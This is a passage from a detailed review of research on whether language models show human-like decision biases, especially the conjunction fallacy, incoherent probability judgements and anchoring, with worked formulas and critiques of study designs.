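GPT-3 chose the feminist bank teller in Binz and Schulz's battery. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri and colleagues (2023) avoided the famous wording by writing a new problem for GPT-3.5 about a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who sits reading in a café. GPT-3.5 had to judge whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. People did better than GPT-3.5, but the test isn't ideal. Someone who reads in cafés very probably likes reading, so the wrong option is almost as likely as the right one.

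*Analyzing Large language models chatbots* (Peruchini and Teixeira, April 2024) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and Google's Gemini on the original problem 68 times each. ChatGPT was right 98.5 percent of the time and Gemini 92.6 percent, so the problem was no longer much use for testing chatbots. The paper also introduced a new problem about Mary, a 22-year-old science student who is vegetarian, jogs and has three dogs. Asked whether Mary was more likely to be a waitress or a waitress active in the environmental cause, ChatGPT was right only 42.6 percent of the time and Gemini 58.8 percent.

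Each chatbot mentioned the conjunction rule or the conjunction fallacy in 98.5 percent of its answers about Linda and in none of its answers about Mary. Some correct answers about Mary gave a wrong reason, such as that waitressing is a common job. Only 19.1 percent of ChatGPT's answers gave reasoning that agreed with the rule. Mentioning the fallacy did not ensure a correct answer either. On the eight-statement version of the Linda problem, Gemini mentioned it 42.6 percent of the time but ranked the two statements correctly only 16.2 percent of the time.

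Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, made the comparison more systematic. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on hundreds of pairs of problems that had the same logic but differed in some detail. Pairs where a model gets both versions right, or both wrong, reveal nothing about the effect of the change, so the test uses only the others. Suppose a model gets only the original right in 40 pairs and only the altered version right in 10. The test statistic is then

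(40 − 10) ÷ √(40 + 10) ≈ 4.2

If the change made no difference, this would seldom be above 2.

Before asking a new question, they showed the model a solved Linda problem, either in its original form or with Linda renamed Bob. All the models did worse when the example used Bob. They also replaced the added detail in the longer option with something unrelated to the description. For example, Kai is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage, and the longer option said either that he belongs to a cultural preservation organisation or that he is learning the ukulele. The models generally did better with the unrelated detail. They also did better on questions about Taylor Swift's next tour when an unknown name replaced hers.

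Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on superficial patterns instead of genuine reasoning, because a genuine reasoner would give the same answer each time. By that standard most people aren't genuine reasoners either, since a detail that fits the description misleads them about Linda. The ukulele result therefore looks like a human error. But it is hard to imagine a student who understood the solution for Linda and missed it when the name was Bob, so the Bob result is much better evidence that the models were relying on their memory of a famous text.

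Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, removed the tempting details by replacing words in the café problem with meaningless codes. The options became "X is b321" and "X is b321 who 4l5i". They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, and the codes lowered the rate of conjunction fallacies. In a separate experiment, models that reasoned step by step also made fewer of them. Removing the stereotype may well explain the effect of the codes, but a sentence about X and b321 also looks like a logic exercise, and a model could treat it as one. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

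A model that relies too heavily on its memory of the puzzle could also make the opposite mistake. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a version that states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The second is certain because the question states it, but someone who remembered only that the answer is "bank teller" would get it wrong. The paper presents the solution from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as an example of "reasoning delirium".

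The gap between famous and altered versions hasn't entirely disappeared. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each option. On the original conjunction task, Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses. On an edited version, which again compared an occupation with the same occupation plus membership of an activist group, it chose wrongly in all 500, giving the correct option an average probability of under 3 percent. Because these 500 responses all concern one edited problem, they show that Jev reliably fails on that problem, but not how many others it would fail on.

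### Asking for probabilities instead of a choice

A choice between two options reveals little about how a model handles probability, and it leaves open what the model takes "probable" to mean. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 for numbers. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. For each pair they asked for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including these two:

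P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

When people make such estimates, the first sum averages about zero but the second is too high. All four language models showed the same pattern. The larger models' sums were closer to zero, though none of the models was fully coherent.

The Bayesian Sampler model is a simple theory that explains the pattern in people. In this model, a person estimates a probability by imagining a few cases, then pulls the result towards 50 percent because a few cases aren't much evidence. Suppose each estimate equals 0.8 times the underlying probability, plus 0.1. The first sum adds two estimates and subtracts two, so the extra 0.1s cancel. The second adds two and subtracts one, which leaves an error of 0.1.

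The same theory can produce a conjunction fallacy. Suppose A has an underlying probability of 10 percent and "A and B" has one of 8 percent. The person's estimate for A is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1, or 18 percent. If "A and B" is harder to imagine, the person considers fewer cases and pulls the estimate further towards 50 percent, perhaps to 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.25, or 29 percent. The person then rates the conjunction as more likely than A alone, even though the underlying probabilities are consistent.

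Zhu and Griffiths suggest that language models do something similar, because under certain assumptions predicting the next word amounts to a form of Bayesian inference. Their data don't establish this cause, and they acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise distorts the estimates, fits the results about as well. They also found that a model's repeated estimates varied most near 50 percent, as people's do. But estimates near 0 or 100 percent have little room to vary, so almost any noisy judge would show this pattern.

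### GPT-5 in the place of 553 people

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) make the most detailed comparison with people in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. They cite 2024 studies by Yax and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues as showing that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 often made such errors, sometimes more than people did, and that GPT-4 made fewer. To test whether GPT-5's remaining errors resembled people's, they used an existing study, conducted shortly before the 2020 presidential election, in which Americans judged whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states.

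Each participant made 78 judgements about three states. The first six were simple, such as the chance that Biden wins Ohio. The other 72 combined two states using "and", "or" or "given that". For each of 553 participants, Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 a persona with the same age, gender, education and home state, such as "a 54-year-old female with a bachelor's degree living in Ohio". They also gave it the instructions people had received, which were to give a first impression, as a whole number from 0 to 100, as though the result of the election were still unknown. For each answer, its context included only the persona, the instructions and its seven most recent questions and answers, a limit meant to approximate human working memory.

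Two scores measure the conjunction errors. The single score adds up the amounts by which the estimate for "A and B" exceeds the estimate for A and the estimate for B, counting zero where it doesn't exceed them. The double score is the amount by which it exceeds the higher of the two. For P(A) = 0.30, P(B) = 0.60 and P(A and B) = 0.40:

single score = (0.40 − 0.30) + 0 = 0.10

double score = 0, because 0.40 is less than 0.60

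If the estimate for "A and B" were 0.70 instead, the single score would be 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 and the double score would be 0.10. This is a double fallacy, in which the combination gets a higher probability than either of its parts. A disjunction fallacy is judging "A or B" less probable than A or than B, when it must be at least as probable as each.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" judgements with a fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
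| Double fallacies, as a share of those | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "Or" judgements with a fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Double fallacies, as a share of those | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average error in the total for two candidates in one state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average error in the total for all four outcomes in two states | 125 points | 0.1 points |
| Correlation between "and" and "or" errors | 0.03 | 0.97 |

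In the two rows on totals, the correct sum is 100 percent. People's totals for the four outcomes were off by an average of 125 points. A total can't fall short of 100 by more than 100 points, so an average error that large means that many people's totals were above 200.

GPT-5 made about half as many single fallacies as people, but double fallacies made up only about 0.1 percent of its "and" judgements, compared with about 22 percent of people's. If GPT-5 simply reasoned like a more careful person, both kinds would probably be rarer, but neither would almost disappear. Personas that made many "and" errors also nearly always made many "or" errors, while among people the two error rates were almost uncorrelated.

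### Why GPT-5's errors go together

Imannezhad and colleagues point out that this pattern fits an early "quantum" model of human judgement. Such models use the mathematics of quantum mechanics without assuming any quantum physics in the brain. In this one, a person considers the more likely event first, which changes how they judge the other. The model allows single fallacies, rules out double ones, and predicts that errors with "and" and "or" will be correlated. But the researchers also say the correlation might arise because GPT-5 makes so few errors of either kind.

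Ordinary probability and a little inconsistency could also explain most of it. GPT-5's average estimates come to about 68 percent for Trump winning Ohio and 91 percent for Missouri. States tend to swing together, so his chance of winning both should be only slightly below 68 percent. If GPT-5 gives 68 percent for Ohio and, many questions later, 70 percent for winning both states, the result is a single fallacy by two points. For a double fallacy, its estimate for winning both would have to exceed 91 percent.

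The same slip can produce an "or" error. In this task, the opposite of Trump winning both states is Biden winning at least one. If GPT-5's estimates for opposites add up to 100, it will give Biden a 30 percent chance of winning at least one state, which is less than the 32 percent it gave him for Ohio alone. Each "and" error would then come with an equal "or" error, which would explain why the two rates are almost identical and why the correlation is so high. People's estimates for opposites were off by about 25 points even in a single state, so their "and" and "or" errors don't have to match. Comparing each "and" estimate with the "or" estimate for the opposite outcome would be an easy way to check this explanation.

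If it is right, many of GPT-5's fallacies are tiny, and the 18.8 percent figure makes them sound worse than they are because it counts a one-point error the same as a forty-point one. The average scores were indeed close to zero.

The memory limit may also have affected where the errors appeared. GPT-5 answered the six simple questions first, so it could see all its earlier answers and make each pair of candidates add up to 100. From the eighth combined question on, it could no longer see any of its simple estimates. It therefore answered 65 of the 72 combined questions without the numbers that the fallacy scores compare those answers with. This may explain why GPT-5 was almost perfect on the totals but not on the fallacy scores. Memory can't explain the whole difference between GPT-5 and people, because people also gave their simple estimates together and still got the totals badly wrong.

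### What the personas add

The personas' age, gender and education made no clear difference to GPT-5's error rates, apart from a weak interaction between gender and education, but the choice of states made a large difference. The 553 personas are therefore more like repeated runs of one model than different subjects. Pooling the two sets of states probably raised the correlation between the errors, since the set that produced more of one kind of error could also produce more of the other.

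The design shows that describing a person and asking for first impressions isn't enough to make GPT-5 reproduce human errors. A researcher who replaced survey respondents with personas like these would get answers about probability that are far too coherent. GPT-5 may still be able to imitate people with a fuller prompt, since this one gave only a few demographic facts and no examples of how people had answered. GPT-5 also ran at its default level of reasoning, so it could work out its answers even when asked for first impressions, while people were giving quick impressions.

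Imannezhad and colleagues argue that their comparison is conservative because everything they did to make GPT-5 act like a person should have produced more fallacies. This is plausible for the personas and the request for first impressions, but less so for the memory limit. GPT-5 would otherwise have answered each question with no memory of the others, so giving it a memory of seven exchanges may have helped it stay consistent. They didn't test other memory lengths.

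GPT-5 might have avoided errors because the result of the 2020 election was in its training data, so a follow-up test ran 100 of the personas again with questions about unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates in 2028. The rate of conjunction fallacies fell further, to 12.9 percent, so training on the 2020 result clearly did not explain the low rate.

### Newer models without a memory

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models with no memory between questions. The test uses the law of total probability, which says that an overall estimate must agree with its parts. Suppose a model says there is a 70 percent chance that a news source is careful. It also says that the source's claim is 90 percent likely to be true if the source is careful, and 40 percent likely if it isn't. Asked directly about the claim, the model should then say

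0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

On average, GPT-6.1 Sol came within 1.5 percentage points of its own implied answers and Claude Opus 5.5 came within 1.9, so a model can be nearly coherent without seeing its earlier answers. All seven models were very close on plain calculations with every number supplied. The larger discrepancies came mostly from problems that described the evidence in words and asked about a claim with several linked parts. On those, Claude Haiku 5.5 was off by an average of 0.80 on the log-odds scale, or about 19 percentage points for an estimate near 50 percent.

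The direction of these errors depended on the model. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give a combined claim a higher probability than their estimates for its parts implied, as people do when they commit the conjunction fallacy. Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give it a lower probability than its estimates implied. So not every language model shares the human tendency, even to a small degree.

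Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate persistent errors from noise. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally far off on average, but GLM's errors mostly changed with the wording, while more of Gemini's stayed the same.

### Whether a model's fallacy excuses ours

The philosopher Kevin Dorst has used GPT-4's mistakes to defend human reasoning. Psychologists have taken the conjunction fallacy, overconfidence and the gambler's fallacy as evidence that people don't use probabilities to handle uncertainty. But GPT-4 runs on probabilities, performs very well on difficult exams, and makes all these errors too. It recognised the original Linda problem, but chose the conjunction when Dorst changed the case slightly. Dorst cautiously concludes that these errors are poor evidence against the view that a system uses probabilities. A more radical conclusion is that they may be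 signs of good reasoning. Calling Linda a feminist bank teller is more informative than calling her a bank teller, and perhaps people sensibly give up some accuracy for the extra information.

An obvious reply is that GPT-4 learned to predict human text, so it reproduces human mistakes. Dorst answers that GPT-4 would then be about as clever as the average internet user, when it is far better. Its training text also contains plenty of correct explanations of the Linda problem, so he asks why it would learn the right answers to law school exams but not to this. Critics respond that a text predictor predicts what a particular kind of writer would say in a particular context, not what an average person would say. It can therefore write like an expert in an exam and like an ordinary person when casually asked about someone's job. This explains fairly well why GPT-4 can be brilliant and still make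 such errors, and why the famous wording brings out the textbook answer.

A bigger problem with the argument is that GPT-4's probabilities are about words. Giving the token "b" a probability of 0.9 isn't the same as judging that Linda is 90 percent likely to be a feminist bank teller. A program could calculate the probabilities of words exactly without having consistent estimates of the probabilities of events. When psychologists deny that people reason with probabilities, they mean probabilities of events. The cautious conclusion is still true, but it shows only that a system can use probabilities somewhere in its workings and still make incoherent judgements. Zhu and Griffiths's theory would support Dorst better, because it explains incoherent answers as the product of coherent estimates of events, but it is so far only a conjecture about models.

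GPT-5's results are evidence against the radical conclusion. If the fallacy were a by-product of good reasoning, better models should keep making it, but GPT-5 made it about a third as often as people. Dorst could reply that newer models have learned to treat these questions as mathematics, which might make them better at tests without making them better at everyday communication. That could explain the difference on the Linda problem, but it doesn't explain the election task, where the chances people gave Trump and Biden of winning a single state added up to a total that missed 100 percent by an average of 25 points. Neither of those answers is more informative than the other, so people had nothing to gain by giving up accuracy.

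## Anchoring, and whether more thinking removes it

The conjunction rule holds for any pair of events, so breaking it is always a mistake. Anchoring is harder to judge, because a number mentioned before a question should sometimes change the answer. Researchers also use anchoring to test reasoning models. If it comes from answering too quickly, a model that writes out its thinking first should show less of it.

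### How far a number pulls

People in the wheel-of-fortune experiment watched the wheel stop, so they had good reason to ignore the number, but it still moved their estimates. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* describes work by Englich and colleagues (2006) in which experienced legal professionals shifted their sentencing decisions towards random numbers, including numbers they had rolled themselves with two dice.

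Psychologists usually produce anchoring by asking whether a quantity is higher or lower than some number, then asking for an estimate. In a simpler version, they only mention a number before asking for the estimate. For example, they might say that a slot machine stopped on 114, then ask how much a pelican weighs.

In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman introduced an anchoring index to measure the pull:

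(median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 for people who ignore the anchors and 1 for people who repeat them. For the wheel of fortune, it is 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual range for people.

Jhang calculates the index with logarithms, which suits quantities that people misjudge by a factor, such as populations or distances. Suppose the true value is 300. One anchor is 450, too high by a factor of 1.5, and the other is 200, too low by the same factor. The estimates that follow are 330 and 280. The index is then

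(ln 330 − ln 280) ÷ (ln 450 − ln 200) = 0.164 ÷ 0.811 ≈ 0.20

The gap between the estimates is about a fifth as wide as the gap between the anchors. The plain formula also gives 0.20 here (50 ÷ 250), but the two formulas give different results when the anchors are far apart. With anchors of 100 and 10,000 and estimates of 500 and 2,000, the plain index is 0.15 and the logarithmic one is 0.30. The logarithmic index seems fairer, since the higher anchor quadrupled the estimate.

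### When a number deserves some weight

Suppose someone's own best guess is 300, and a source then gives a figure of 450. If the possible errors in both figures follow a bell curve on the log scale, Bayes' rule says how much of the distance the guess should move:

share = U² ÷ (U² + E²)

U is the uncertainty in the person's own guess, and E is the typical error of the source. If U and E are equal, the share is one half, so the guess should rise to about 367. If the source had given 200 instead, the guess should have fallen to about 245.

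A perfect reasoner's logarithmic anchoring index would equal this share. An index of 0.20 would be correct for a source whose typical error was twice the person's own uncertainty. If the number came from spinning a wheel, the correct index would be zero, because a random number has no bearing on the answer. So the index can't show that a model is biased unless we also know where the number came from and how uncertain the model's initial estimate was.

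Many tests leave it unclear whether the anchor is informative. One of Huang and colleagues' questions is how many fjords Norway has, and whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500. Nothing in the question indicates that 2,500 is random, and people who ask such questions usually pick a number that isn't absurd, so it is reasonable for anyone who is unsure to move their estimate some way towards it.

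*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) clearly shows the effect of knowledge. It tested gpt-oss-120B, a reasoning model from OpenAI with downloadable weights. On general-knowledge questions, the model's median index was exactly zero. On questions about quantities the experimenters had invented, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. Naming the anchoring effect in the prompt did not change the first result or lower the second.

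The paper contrasts this with people, who partly rely on an anchor when they have partial knowledge. But an index near 1 isn't obviously a mistake when the quantity is imaginary and the prompt contains only one clue about it. The model also rejected implausibly small anchors on 3 to 4 percent of the invented items, giving estimates many orders of magnitude higher.

A model's resistance to anchors seems to depend more on its confidence than on whether it is right. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested versions of Llama and Qwen with irrelevant numbers and found that models resisted the anchor when they were confident, even if they were wrong. High anchors also had more effect than low ones. The formula above would produce the link between confidence and resistance if a model treated every number as weak evidence. That would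 be sensible for most text, where numbers near a question are usually relevant, but wrong when the number is irrelevant. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) takes the same finding to mean that anchoring is a failure of robustness and not simply a lack of knowledge.

Sometimes a model should ignore even a useful clue. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) finds that showing an earlier score to models that grade answers makes their grades less independent. The earlier score may well be informative, but someone who asks for a second grade wants to combine it with the first. If the second grader has already moved towards the first grade, the combination counts that grade twice.

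### Stronger models and reasoning models

Studies from 2024 and 2025 seem to conflict on whether better models are less prone to anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions with a high or a low hint, and concluded that the stronger models were consistently biased. Of 162 differences between answers given after the high and low hints, 151 were in the direction of the hint. According to Jhang, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the hint solved the problem.

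That count records the direction of each shift but not its size, so a model that moved by 1 percent would look as biased as one that copied the hint. Huang and colleagues also say that some of the hints were facts or expert opinions. Moving towards an expert's figure is often right.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025), models negotiated prices, with the seller instructed to exploit anchoring. Reasoning models were less prone to anchoring, while the personality traits given to the models made no significant difference. However, an opening price may be evidence of what the seller will accept.

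Huang and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with 11 models and 100 questions. Sixty questions used the two-step method and 40 mentioned an irrelevant number. The models answered each question 100 times under each condition. A two-step question counted as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. For irrelevant numbers, the answer had to change by more than 20 percent on average. These are the results for six of the models:

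| Model | Average index, two-step | Two-step questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

The two reasoning models at the bottom of the table did best overall, but their lead over GPT-4o was small. Of the 60 two-step questions, GPT-4o was anchored on 22, Qwen3 on 20 and DeepSeek-R1 on 19. On irrelevant numbers, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o. The reasoning models also differ from the others in size and training, so the table can't show that thinking caused the improvement.

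Both measures also ignore direction. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of the index because a few answers moved away from the anchor, so even a shift that isn't human-like counts as anchoring. Jhang reviewed the 60 two-step questions for reuse and found that 19 had no factual answer, because they asked about things like preferences or bargaining. It is hard to say how much a suggested number should influence the answers to those questions.

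The disagreement with Lou and Sun is therefore smaller than it looks. GPT-4o was still anchored on more than a quarter of Huang and colleagues' questions. Stronger models can be less anchored on average and still move towards a hint nearly every time.

Small design choices can widen such disagreements. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates this with anchoring, varying the model, the instructions, the distance and placement of the anchor, the question, and the treatment of outliers to produce 2,430 versions of the same experiment. A researcher who runs only a few of them can get a result that the others would contradict. *AnchorBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, addresses part of the problem. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and introduces them through different parts of the prompt.

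### Tracing the anchor's influence

Valencia-Clavijo tried to measure how much the anchor itself contributes to an answer, using six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. With the original anchors of 10 and 65, the typical shift was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 for people on the original question. Dividing the models' shift by the 55-point gap between the anchors gives an index of about 0.13.

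For the attribution, Valencia-Clavijo divided each prompt into four parts: the scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor. The three parts other than the anchor can be present or absent in eight combinations. For each combination, Valencia-Clavijo subtracted an answer's log-probability without the anchor from its log-probability with the anchor. The average of the eight differences is called a Banzhaf value, after a method for measuring voting power. Valencia-Clavijo then averaged these values over all answers from 0% to 100%.

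The results often didn't match the models' behaviour. For example, GPT-Neo's estimates usually rose with the higher anchor, while the anchor's measured contribution fell. The last averaging step could explain this. If an anchor raised the log-probability of all 101 answers by the same amount, its measured contribution would rise but the estimate wouldn't change. The average shows whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely, when the question is whether it makes high percentages more likely than low ones.

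Huang and colleagues disrupted Llama-3.1-8B's processing of a prompt, then restored its activations one place at a time to see which ones brought back the original answer. The activations for the anchor mattered only before the middle layers. Huang and colleagues call the effect shallow and suggest that later reasoning can dilute it. The evidence is thin because it comes from ten questions and one small model. Any word early in a prompt might also show the same pattern, because its influence has to travel to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins.

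### The same model with more time to think

Kraishan more directly tested the effect of thinking by comparing models that think with closely related models that don't, and by varying the thinking limit among 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The experiment used the seven models and 30 items described earlier, which cover six biases, and made 12,350 calls.

Each item has a plain version and a version with the biasing detail, and the model answers on a scale of n options. The signed bias score is

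s = k × (average option with the detail − average option without it) ÷ (n − 1)

The factor k is +1 or −1 and is supposed to make s positive when the answer moves in the same direction as people's answers. For example, if the average choice on an 11-point scale rises from 5.0 to 6.6 and k is +1, then s is 1.6 ÷ 10, or 0.16. The size of the bias is |s|. Unlike the anchoring index, neither s nor |s| is adjusted for how far away the anchor was.

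A thinking limit is only a request, and the models treated it very differently. Kraishan therefore recorded the tokens they actually used. The averages per call were:

| Thinking limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

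Only Claude's thinking stayed within the limit and grew noticeably with it, though it used less than a tenth of the largest limit. The service that passed on the requests converted the limit for GPT-5.1 into a general level of effort, which was the same for all three positive limits. GPT-5.1 produced only 118 tokens of thinking when the limit was 8,192, so a study that reported only the requested limits would have overstated how much thinking it tested. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest positive limit. Their thinking also couldn't be switched off, so Kraishan excluded their runs at a limit of zero and used similar models without thinking for the comparison.

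Thinking did not make the models less biased. In all four families, the reasoning model had a slightly higher average |s| than its non-reasoning counterpart. For GPT-5.1, it was 0.299 with thinking and 0.243 without. Across the families, the difference was +0.031, with a 95 percent interval from −0.010 to +0.074 (p = .157), so it could easily be chance. Given this interval, thinking is unlikely to have reduced the average size of the bias on items like these by more than about 4 percent.

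Longer thinking did not reliably help either. For each model, Kraishan estimated how much |s| changed with every doubling of the tokens used. The change for Claude was +0.003, indistinguishable from zero, and neither DeepSeek-R1 nor Qwen3 showed a reliable trend. For GPT-5.1, the bias grew by 0.008 per doubling (p = .018), but this result in effect compares no thinking with a little thinking. These results do not extend to thinking beyond about 3,400 tokens, the most that any model averaged on an item.

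Loss aversion and framing largely determine the pooled result, so it is weaker evidence about anchoring than it seems. The average score had a magnitude of 0.59 for loss aversion, 0.34 for framing and 0.16 for anchoring. For anchoring alone, Qwen3 with thinking had the lowest score of the seven models (0.11) and Claude without thinking had the highest (0.20), which fits Huang and colleagues' results better than the pooled figure does. However, anchoring did not decline reliably as the models used more tokens.

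Of the six biases, only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. Framing reliably went in the opposite direction, with an average score of −0.34, but that minus sign may be wrong because of the doubt raised earlier about Kraishan's subtraction. If the signs are wrong, the models' framing effect is strongly human-like. The sizes of the scores would stay the same, so the findings about thinking don't depend on the signs.

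A fixed k can't always give the right sign for anchoring, because the formula doesn't contain the anchor. Seeing 87 percent should raise the answer of a model that would have chosen 50 percent, but lower the answer of one that would have chosen 100 percent.

### What five items can show

Ten runs of seven models at several limits produced 85 scores for each bias, but those scores came from only five items, and one badly worded item could distort every model's scores. Kraishan therefore averaged the scores for each item and tested the five averages, which is the right approach but leaves very little data.

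Loss aversion had the largest average score of the six biases, but scores varied so much across its five items that the result wasn't statistically reliable. Anchoring had a much smaller average, but its result was reliable because its five items had similar scores.

The small number of items also limits the most practical finding. In an extra condition, Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered anchoring on all five items (p = .057). A simpler test that counts only the direction of each change would have given p = .063, the chance that five coin tosses all land the same way. That is the lowest value the test can give with five items, so it could not have reached the usual threshold of .05. More items might well settle whether restating the numbers reduces anchoring.

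They might also confirm an effect too small to be of much use. Kraishan is right that one line of instructions reduced anchoring when extra thinking didn't, but restating the numbers lowered the average score by only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and DeepSeek-V3's score rose.

Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on the questions where anchoring was mild. If mentioning the anchor helps a model resist it, we might expect more mentions on those questions. Perhaps a model mentions the anchor when it has little else to go on. In that case, the mention is a symptom of uncertainty, and forbidding it wouldn't help.

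### Random numbers and reliable sources

Jhang's experiment comes closest to separating noise from evidence. Each of its 50 questions has a factual answer, and the anchors are that answer multiplied and divided by 1.5. The prompt attributes the same anchor to an unrelated random-number generator in one condition and to a reliable reference source in the other. A model that distinguishes noise from evidence should have a higher index in the second condition, unless it can already answer the question correctly and so can properly ignore the anchor in both.

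In trial runs, two of the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (both versions), could already answer too many of the questions, so Jhang dropped their planned anchoring tests and reported their results only descriptively. Jhang ran the planned tests on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found no reliable pull from random numbers. The average index for random numbers was small for both Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol. The six configurations differed in how they responded to whether the number came from a random generator or a reliable source.

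In older and smaller models, the anchoring effect can be large, and changing the question can alter it unpredictably. Jhang asked for either a single estimate or five weighted estimates, which a program then averaged. The indexes for random numbers are below, with the estimates each would imply in brackets if the true value were 300 and the anchors were 200 and 450.

| Model | One estimate | Five weighted estimates |
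|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without thinking | 0.946 (204 and 440) | 0.338 (262 and 344) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.039 (295 and 305) | 0.197 (277 and 325) |

When asked for one estimate, Qwen3-8B nearly repeated a number that the prompt had called random. Asking for five estimates instead removed almost two thirds of this anchoring effect. For gpt-oss-120B, the effect was negligible with one estimate but five times as large with five. Jhang presents these figures as descriptive, not as confirmed differences, but they are a good reason not to recommend the method for models in general.

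The low figure for gpt-oss-120B also agrees with its index of zero on general knowledge in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. But its index was near 1 for invented quantities, so calling a model "resistant to anchoring" means little without saying what the questions were about.

### Other ways of asking

Asking for several estimates had equally mixed effects on Jhang's other tasks. In one, the prompt says that an outcome has happened and then asks how likely it is, so the answer should be 100 percent. Asking for five estimates raised gpt-oss-120B's average error by 10.7 percentage points, the largest confirmed effect in the study, but lowered Sonnet's by 4.2 points.

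A small pilot on four problems suggested that changing the scale could weaken an anchor. When GPT-4o-mini gave several estimates on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100, the difference between its estimates with high and low anchors fell from 3.27 to 0.87 percentage points. In a larger test of a related idea, scales ending at 13 or 15 increased four models' average error on probability problems by 6.8 to 11.5 points. That test didn't include anchors, but weakening an anchor does little good if it makes the answers less accurate.

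Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models, with similarly mixed results. Telling the models to think carefully slightly increased the share of anchored questions, from 34.7 to 36.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40 to 43 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Giving Llama relevant background information raised its share to 50.5 percent. Making the model set out a standard for its answer before giving one worked best. This lowered Llama's share to 24.7 percent, but it left Qwen's almost unchanged at 40.8 percent and made Qwen worse on irrelevant numbers.

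### Written reasoning and slow thought

Psychologists often explain such biases with a dual-process theory, in which a fast, automatic process produces a first answer and a slower, more deliberate one may correct it. In this theory, anchoring occurs when the first answer is too close to the anchor and the correction doesn't go far enough. A reasoning model's written thinking looks like the slow process, so more of it should reduce bias. Kraishan tested that prediction and found no support for it within the range of thinking lengths that the models produced.

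Written reasoning can correct some biases. Jhang gave four models problems about a population made up of two groups. One version of each problem described the groups by their success rates and the other by their failure rates, but both asked for the same overall probability. When the models answered directly, their answers to the two versions differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points. When the prompt asked for a short written calculation first, the gap disappeared. On problems that required Bayes' rule, the average error fell from 5.05 points to 0.76.

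The difference is probably that these problems can be calculated. Each step depends on the figures in the problem, so the result replaces whatever the model would have guessed. Kraishan's items include questions that no calculation can answer, such as how much of a budget a manager should spend on a promotion. A model that writes another 500 tokens on such a question may only be elaborating a guess that the anchor has already moved. Factual estimates fall in between, since a model can sometimes work out a quantity from others it knows. This could explain why Huang and colleagues found a modest advantage for reasoning models and Kraishan found none. A fair test would give the same reasoning models the same anchors on questions that differ only in whether a calculation is possible.

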